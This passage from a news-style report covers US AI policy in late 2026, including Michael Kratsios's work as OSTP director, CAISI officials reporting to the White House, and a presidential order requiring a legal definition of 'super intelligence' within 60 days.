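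Kupor told Curi that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. Kratsios defended a similar approach, regulation by sector, in January. The group has 120 days for its work, a period that will end around 1 February 2027 if it began with Trump's announcement.

### What Kratsios still does

Kratsios is still director of OSTP, but his public work in late 2026 has mostly concerned science and diplomacy. He attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September and discussed science policy in an October interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. In *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, Donovan (2026) disputed his claim in the interview that science is slowing down, calling the evidence "relatively weak". Kratsios also spoke at a White House science summit on 9 October and still helps lead the Genesis Mission.

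He may have gained influence over model testing, because CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Trump's 29 September order renaming AI also gave Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The definition could be broad enough to cover an ordinary spam filter, or so narrow that it leaves out most of the systems that agencies use. It could not change the definitions of AI that Congress has already written into law.

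The 60 days ended on 28 November. On 4 December, the White House's news page for OSTP listed no such definition, and its newest item was a technology agreement with Finland from 29 October. Kratsios may have sent Trump a draft privately.
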